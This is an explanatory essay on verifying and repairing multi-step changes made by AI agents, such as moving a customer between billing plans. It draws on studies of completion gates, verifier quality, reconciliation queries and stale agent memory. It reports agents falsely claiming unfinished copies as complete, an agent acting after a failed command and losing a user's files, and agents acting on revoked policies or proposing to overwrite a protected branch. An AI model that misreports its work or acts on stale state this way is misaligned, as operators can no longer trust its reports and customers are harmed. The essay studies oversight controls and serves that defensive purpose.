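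Mansoor and colleagues tested the layer in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. They ran each method 25 times on each task at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, the simulator had a 35% chance of causing a timeout after the request was sent, and smaller chances of causing other faults.

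| Task, at the highest fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, checking first | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison favours the layer, because the researchers told the plain agent to retry without checking and not to use keys. With 25 runs per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. The paper describes the fall in duplicates as significant in every setting, but the p-values for two of the six comparisons are 0.050 and 0.062, which narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

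In customer activation, a run could count as a success despite producing duplicates, because the published postconditions list only what must be present. The plain agent succeeded in 64% of runs and produced duplicates in 72%, so at least 9 of the 25 runs (36%) did both. With the layer, all 25 runs succeeded, though five contained duplicates. Those five would have failed under an absence condition that ruled out repeated messages and records.

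In a separate test on customer activation at the middle fault level, the researchers compared the full layer with a version that checked after an ambiguous response but never retried.

| Method | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, but never retry | About 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | About 72% | About 28% |

Checking without retrying did best, possibly because each retry is another chance for a fault or a duplicate. But it beat checking with retrying by only eight percentage points, which would be two runs in a set of 25. The result is therefore stronger evidence for checking than against retrying.

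### Checking until a deadline

This layer runs its check only after an ambiguous response, so a company needs another check at the end of the job. That check has to allow for delays. If the agent cancels plan A at 10:00:00 and the billing system takes 12 seconds to show the cancellation, a program that checks at 10:00:03 will wrongly report that the agent skipped it. The agent might then try to cancel A again.

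Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, studied such delays in a live file-storage service with several sites, where changes take time to spread between sites. Agents running on seven models had to copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site. A program outside the agent's session read the service's state every three seconds for 30 seconds. A run met its obligation if at least one reading by the deadline showed the required result, and a failed reading couldn't count as success.

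The researchers first let the agents report freely. Of 56 copying runs with no added faults, 23 missed the deadline, and agents reported 21 of those as complete. In 20 of the 21, the agent had done a read-back, which is a query after a change to check what the records now contain.

| What the agent had read before its false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing had arrived at the target site, but it reported success anyway | 6 |
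| The transfer job had started successfully, though the target still held no data | 5 |
| The file did arrive, but only after the deadline | 5 |
| The parent folder had a size above zero, which the agent mistook for the file | 4 |
| The agent read nothing | 1 |

So requiring an agent to look at the records isn't enough. A billing agent could make the same kind of mistake by treating a lower total bill as proof that plan A was gone. The program avoids the second and fourth mistakes in the table because somebody decided in advance which value it must read.

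Orzechowski and colleagues also tested what would have happened if a program had read the state only once, when the agent reported. For copying, a single reading worked almost as well as repeated ones, wrongly accepting 1 of 23 missed deadlines, but for deletion it wrongly accepted 9 of 16. They don't explain the difference. Under their rules, a satisfactory reading before the deadline would normally have counted as success, so the single readings probably came too late or didn't check the full condition.

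The program counted the file as deleted only if its path was gone and no site still held data under its internal identifier, which the researchers had saved before the agent started. Without that identifier, the program could have confirmed only that the file's name had disappeared. A billing check should likewise save plan A's identifier at the start, in case the agent deletes the record that links the plan to the customer.

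The repeated readings had no errors in this comparison only because the researchers used them to define the right answer. The number of late arrivals also depends on the deadline. Four of the 23 missed copies arrived after the 30-second deadline, and a 25-second deadline would have produced 13 late arrivals. (The breakdown of false reports lists five late arrivals, not four.) A company should base the deadline on how long its own systems usually take.

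Removals probably need a stricter rule than this study used. Suppose the billing system reactivates any plan that still has seats. Plan A might be cancelled at 10:00:12 and active again at 10:00:20, and a program that stopped at the first reading showing the cancellation would miss the reactivation. It would be safer to keep reading until the deadline and require the last reading to show the plan as cancelled too.

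### The completion gate

The check has little effect if the agent can ignore it. A completion gate is software that withholds the success report until the check passes. For the plan change, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes that the job is complete.
2. Separate code runs the check until the deadline.
3. If every condition holds, the code releases the success report.
4. If not, the code returns the unmet condition, such as "Plan A is still active", and the agent carries on working.
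5. After a fixed number of failures, the code stops the run and passes it to a person.

*VReAct* (2026) describes a way to build such checks into agents. The software that controls the agent enforces the verdict, so the agent can't ignore a rejection. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a similar gate that allows completion only if every required claim passes. Its guarantee depends on the requirements being right, so this gate would also fail if plan A were left off the list.

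The gate's evidence also has to come from outside the agent. In the file-storage study, an operator set the conditions before the run, and the agent never saw the program's readings. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that use desktop computers, has a second model do the checking. This model is given only the original instruction and the state of the machine, and it can't edit the work. It has to find the actual file or record that the instruction names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

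Orzechowski and colleagues ran their copying task again with a gate. All 56 runs without an added delay ended in a verified copy, though 29 of them needed a second attempt or a longer wait. In another 56 runs, they delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so every first attempt missed its deadline. Of these, 53 recovered and three ended with a statement that the program couldn't verify the result. All 50 deletion runs succeeded too. Later readings didn't contradict any of the accepted results.

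The gate's response depended on the cause of the failure. If the agent had used the wrong target, the gate restarted the agent with the right one. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the gate waited. A billing gate would need the same distinction, because an agent that has already cancelled A should not have to repeat the request just because the vendor is slow to show the cancellation.

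The gate added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two Claude models whose charges the researchers recorded. Correcting a false completion in billing could easily cost more than that.

Telling the agent the conditions at the start also helps. In a separate comparison, this reduced missed deadlines from 23 of 56 runs to 8. But the agents still reported six of those eight runs as complete, so a company should give the agent the conditions and keep the gate.

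### Who should write the check

People tend to write checks that are too lenient. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited the official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They took each task's correct solution, removed one step, which leaves a change half-finished, or slightly altered one value, and ran the check on the result. On 89 tasks, the check caught every near miss. On 33 others, the check rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near miss. These 33 checks caught only 53% of near misses on average. On the other 24 tasks, the correct solution doesn't change any records, so an agent that did nothing also passed the database comparison.

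Models make the opposite mistake when they write checks, often rejecting correct work. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks, then tried each check on correct and incorrect solutions that the model hadn't seen. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. On tasks that involve changes to records or other stored state, they accepted an average of 27.7% of correct solutions.

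That average of about seven in ten good results rejected comes mostly from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Such checks made 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections in the records that the researchers analysed. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes. Every correct solution in the test used that tool, so the check rejected all nine. The model had tried out its check, but its own trial solution didn't use the tool, and that trial never passed either.

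A company that uses one check for all its plan changes would notice such a fault on the first day. A check that accepts half-finished changes is much harder to notice because everything appears to be going well.

Better instructions can improve the checks that models write. Veritas gives the model a description of the records the check can read, a library of business rules and principles for writing checks. With the same model, this raised agreement with the official verdicts on τ²-bench from 0.56 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of its rules is that a check should rely on the records over the conversation when the records can settle the question. In a task that required an identity check, the ordinary version accepted a run because the customer had given a date of birth in the chat. The Veritas version rejected it because the database had no record of the identity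 check.

Each of these checks used about 1.7 million input tokens, though the system could reuse stored results for more than 90% of them. That is a lot for a check on a single customer but very little for one that a company will use thousands of times. Three researchers worked on both *Veritas* and *VerifierBench*, so the studies aren't fully independent.

The third option is to have a model judge each run instead of writing a program. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use desktop software, compared both methods with human reviewers on 120 tasks. A hand-coded program agreed with the reviewers on 113 tasks and a model judge on 95. Judges can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge that grades all 500 tasks in another benchmark changed its verdict on 72 of them when it scored the same input twice.

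Deletions are particularly hard for a judge to check. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges sometimes accept a run that did only part of the task, and sometimes reject a correct run because the change isn't visible on screen, as when the agent has deleted an item. In the file-storage study, a judge that read only the agent's trace and final answer accepted none of the 16 failed deletions, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful ones. It gave no usable verdict for most of the 56 runs.

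More information about the task may not help a judge that can't see the records. When Advani gave the best-performing judge the full specification of each task, it scored 0.632, about the same as its score of 0.640 without it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent didn't use. If the judge and the agent rely on the same outdated copy of a customer's account, they can agree and both be wrong.

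| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a program | Expert time for each type of change, then almost nothing per run | Accepts incomplete work |
| A model writes a program | Up to a few million tokens for each type of change, then almost nothing per run | Rejects correct work |
| A model judges each run | A model call for every run, which took about four seconds in Advani's tests | Depends on what it can see, and may change between runs |

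For a common operation such as a plan change, a model could draft the program and a person could correct it. The company should then confirm that the program accepts records from a finished change. It should also undo one line of the contract at a time, for example by making A active again, and confirm that the program rejects each version. This takes seven tests for the seven lines of the contract above, plus one with a deleted invoice. Checks written by people usually accept records with an undone line when they shouldn't, and checks written by models usually reject the finished records.

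A judge is still useful for requirements that can't be checked against a record, such as whether the agent's message tells the customer when plan A ends. Microsoft uses a judge for this purpose in ThinkingBox. When an agent adds a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking, a program compares the database with the correct result, and a model checks only whether the reply says that the room is subject to availability.

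## Finding and repairing changes already left half done

A check at the end of each run misses plan changes made before the company introduced the check, changes that staff make by hand, and records that go wrong later. Slack's *data consistency checks* points out that even well-tested code lets some inconsistencies through, for example when a network fault causes an update to succeed in one database but fail in another. Google's *Data Integrity* recommends separate checks within and between databases to catch such errors before users notice them.

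For half-finished changes, a company can use a reconciliation query, which is a scheduled search for combinations of records that should not exist.

### A nightly query for leftover plans

```
every night at 02:00:
    for each customer:
        open_plans = the customer's subscriptions where
                         type is "main plan"
                         and status is not "cancelled"
                         and start date is today or earlier

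        if there are two or more open_plans
           and no approved overlap covers today
           and no plan change began in the last 24 hours:
               report the customer, the plans and their start dates
```

The query doesn't depend on who made the change or what they intended, so it finds interruptions and omissions equally well. The start date excludes a new plan that is waiting for the next billing cycle. The 24-hour limit gives a plan change time to finish. It also lets the query find accounts that an agent marked "plan change in progress" and then left unfinished. Without the limit, the mark would hide those customers from the query forever.

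Some customers have two plans on purpose, perhaps for a month while their staff move across. If the query finds 40 customers with two plans and 30 of them arranged it, three-quarters of the reports are false alarms, and whoever reads them will soon stop reading carefully. The company should record each planned overlap with an end date, so that the query skips it only until then. Without an end date, the query would keep skipping that customer after the month was over, and would never report plan A if it was still active by mistake.

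For access rights, the query compares each employee's permissions with those their current job allows. It needs a list of permissions for each job and a record of exceptions, such as a two-week handover. A second query can look for pairs of permissions that no job should combine, such as approving suppliers and paying invoices.

The query should only report what it finds, not repair it. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* warns that a job that deletes inactive users' data could delete every user's data if one value in its selection criteria were wrong. A billing program that acted on a faulty query could likewise cancel thousands of subscriptions that customers still want. If a company automates repairs, the repair program should stop when the query reports far more cases than usual.

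### Finishing the change or undoing it

When the query finds two active plans, the company can finish the change by cancelling A or undo it by removing B. The right choice depends on what the customer asked for and what has happened since.

Suppose the agent opened B and assigned its 20 seats on 1 March, then stopped without cancelling A or posting the credit. When the company first runs the query on 11 March, 20 people have been working in B for ten days, so it makes sense to finish the change. The company cancels A, removes its seats and the charge scheduled for 15 March, and credits the customer for the overlap and the four prepaid days that remain. Plan A cost $400 for 28 days, so the overlap is worth $142.86 and the remaining days $57.14, for a total credit of $200.

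If the agent had already posted the $200 on 1 March, the repair should not post it again. If the company had found the problem on 20 March, the customer would by then have paid another $400 for A, and the total credit would be $600.

Removing B would return the billing records to their February state, but it would destroy ten days of work, and the customer wanted B anyway. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, demonstrated this kind of loss in small tests. An agent edited a file, another writer later changed a different paragraph, and software then restored the original file, which erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

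In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row added later. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check against that state would have passed.

| Situation when the company finds both plans | Better repair |
|---|---|
| The customer asked for B and has used it | Cancel A and credit the overlap |
| The customer asked for B, nobody has used it, and A has a minimum term until December | Remove B and explain why |
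| The agent opened B for the wrong customer | Remove B, after checking that nobody has put work into it |
| An earlier request to cancel A may still be in progress | Wait, then look again |

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a query can correctly show that a change hasn't happened while an earlier request to make it is still on its way. The paper's system chooses whether to gather evidence, wait, retry, continue with other steps, compensate for completed steps or hand the job to a person. In 58 cases, two models reached a verified completion 9 times when they had only the evidence and 30 times when a planning program also recommended the next action. But the program had a full list of the ways each service might behave, which a billing department would rarely have.

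An agent may also be unable to finish a change with the tools it has. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted four kinds of operation partway through. On tasks that the models could otherwise do, plain retries, idempotency keys and a local log of changes each recovered 0% of runs. Checking the records before retrying recovered 25.9%, all in one task, a cloud deployment. The check showed that the new service already existed, so the agent could skip creating it and move traffic to it. In another task, the available query didn't show a partly finished upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. In a third, an old lock file blocked the work. A repairing agent therefore needs a query that shows what the interrupted operation left behind and a tool that can remove it.

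### What the log must contain

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. A log can supply only the record. Finishing a change requires less information about the past, but also a record of what the change was supposed to include.

| Log entry | Example | Why the repair needs it |
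|---|---|---|
| The request and the list of required changes | "Move her to plan B", with a line for cancelling A | Shows what remains to be done |
| Identifiers of the old and new records | The subscription numbers of A and B | Prevents the repair from cancelling the wrong plan |
| Values before the change | A at $400 a month, with 20 seats | Allows staff to restore A |
| Each call, its idempotency key and its response | "Cancel A" sent at 10:00, no response | Separates an interruption from an omission |
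| The action that undoes each step, and any time limit | Staff can reopen A for 30 days | Shows whether undoing is still possible |
| Later changes to the same records | Two people joined B on 6 March | Shows what undoing would destroy |

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends logging every model output and tool response, and keeping a ledger of compensations for effects that software can't roll back. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, adds that software should log an operation before carrying it out. If it logged the operation afterwards, a crash could leave A cancelled with no record of the attempt.

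The log also has to cover every system involved. As *Planarian* (2026) notes, reverting a local report leaves it inconsistent with a remote database that the agent has already updated.

Even a complete log can be out of date by the time of the repair, because somebody may have cancelled A by hand. The repair should therefore start from the live records. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a design for coding agents in which a resumed run does the same.

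### How leftovers mislead later runs

Suppose the company never ran the query, and on 20 March the customer asks for five more seats. The next agent finds two active plans and adds the seats to A, the old plan. Five people now work in a different plan from their colleagues. The repair was simple on 11 March, but it is now harder because cancelling A would interrupt those five people.

Leftovers from unfinished changes caused this kind of trouble long before AI agents. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the trading firm Knight Capital left a defective, unused function in its order-routing software for years. In 2012 it installed new code on seven servers but not on an eighth. According to the passage Varma quotes in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, orders carrying a flag that Knight had reused for the new code then triggered the old function on the eighth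 server. That server kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

An agent's own memory can also hold leftovers, because many memory systems mark an outdated fact as revoked but keep it. In September, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five such systems for *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, then had agents make a decision that the policy governed. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

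In the main test, two systems exposed agents to the revoked policy, one by default and the other only after the researchers switched off its default filter. Agents using these two systems acted unsafely 699 times in 1,620 trials, or 43.1% of the time. They saw the text of both policies, with the revoked one always ranked first, but not the mark showing which was revoked. Telling agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. Filtering out revoked records before the agents read them lowered it to zero.

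The study is about agent memory, not business databases, so the 43.1% figure can't be used to estimate how often a billing agent would act on an old plan. But a billing tool could easily have the same fault if it returned the names of a customer's plans without their status.

Removing the original record may not be enough. Shen and colleagues also stored agents' unsafe decisions as new records, then gave related tasks to new agents with the filter on. These agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs because nothing marked the new records as revoked. When the memory system processed the decisions as usual, it kept only 12% of them, and new agents acted unsafely in about 8% to 13% of runs. After cancelling a leftover plan, a company should also look for agents' notes that treat the plan as current.

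### What to show a repairing agent

The agent that made the mistake may be a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if the command had worked and lost the files. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

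Agents also rarely return to an earlier state unless told to. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) put agents that operate a computer through its screen into a wrong state. Asking them to return to an earlier state, and describing that state, raised the success rate more than tenfold compared with letting them carry on. The paper also found that a poor attempt at recovery can make matters worse. It is therefore probably better to start a new run with fresh lookups and an exact description of the repair.

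That run still needs an account of what happened. In November, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how that account affects the outcome. The researchers froze an agent just after it had changed a database, then had another model continue the task. They controlled whether the history recorded the change as a success or a failure and, separately, whether the change had actually taken effect.

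| What the database held | Tasks completed when the history reported failure | Tasks completed when the history reported success |
|---|---|---|
| The change had not taken effect | 45% | 28% |
| The change had taken effect | 38% | 49% |

A success receipt for an effect that never happened lowered performance by 17 percentage points. On tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. Only the failure message stated that no data had changed, so part of this difference may come from the wording.

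In another experiment, an agent had saved a wrong value. The next model got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given a note with no useful content. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Much of the truthful note's benefit came from containing the answer. The loss from the rewritten history is more surprising, because it also showed the correct value.

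The researchers chose the errors, so these results don't show how often histories and records disagree in practice. They do make a tidy summary such as "Customer moved to plan B" look risky while A is still active. A better note would be:

> On 1 March, an agent opened plan B and assigned 20 seats. It never tried to cancel plan A, subscription 377. At 09:00 on 11 March, plan A was still active and no credit had been posted. The repair is to cancel plan A, then post a $200 credit.

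If somebody repairs the records while an agent is running, the results of the agent's earlier lookups become out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) found that restoring a workspace did not correct what the agent had already read. When software also corrected those old readings, each of three models recovered on all 40 tasks, though the researchers had built the tasks around this problem.

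### Repairing stored notes before an agent acts

In October, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, presented a system that looks for bad notes in an agent's memory just before the agent acts on them. In their example, a coding agent has a note saying that a shared branch of a project is unprotected, so it proposes to overwrite the branch's history. The project has since protected the branch. StateWise handles the proposal as follows:

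1. It removes or changes one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the note matters.
2. It checks whether each important note is still true, using read-only queries for facts about the system and a question to the developer about anything only the developer can decide.
3. It corrects a wrong note within the project or setting that the evidence covers, and keeps the old version with the reason for the change.
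4. The agent plans again from the corrected notes.
5. A separate check compares the new action with the notes, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If anything important remains unresolved, the agent stops.

In the example, the agent opens a request for others to review its changes instead of overwriting the branch. Peng and colleagues tested the system on 150 coding cases, 25 of which required the agent to stop.

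| The important note | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the bad note made agents safer but hardly more useful, because they still lacked the fact they needed. StateWise did better than agents that had the correct note from the start, so some of its advantage must come from something other than the repair, perhaps its extra checks.

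On a separate set of 150 cases for comparing methods, StateWise scored 88.7%. Prompting agents to refresh their information scored only 42.0%, partly because the agents chose what to inspect and didn't always look. The corrections also lasted. Across 32 sequences of four tasks, agents with StateWise completed all three later tasks correctly 90.6% of the time, while agents left with the wrong note never did.

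Each test had one deliberately faulty note, and the developer's answers were simulated. StateWise also checks notes against the live system, which in billing may itself be wrong. If a note says the customer is on plan A, and A is still active by mistake, the lookup will confirm the note. The company therefore has to run the reconciliation query and repair the billing records first, even if its agents check their notes.

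### When a person should decide

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how easy they are to reverse. They suggest letting an agent proceed within a pre-approved budget when a further action can correct the result at a limited, known cost, and requiring a person to approve each change to access. The boundaries between classes are still uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft classes, and most of the others were stricter.

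If money has already moved, whether an agent should make the repair depends on the amount and the delay. A company could let an agent refund a single $400 charge for plan A a few days after the payment. By 1 August, the customer would have paid five charges, or $2,000, and might have claimed them as expenses or included them in a tax return. A person should then decide between a refund and a credit, correct the accounts and explain the error to the customer.

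How to repair a leftover permission depends on whether the employee has used it. If the finance employee made no payments after the transfer, a manager can approve removing the permission, which finishes the change. If the employee paid a supplier they had also approved, removing the permission won't recover the money, and someone outside the employee's team has to check whether the supplier is real.

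The employee could make more payments while the agent waits for approval. The company could authorise the agent in advance to suspend the payment permission whenever one employee holds both powers. The agent could then list the payments made since the transfer and preserve the logs, but a person should decide whether any of those payments was improper.
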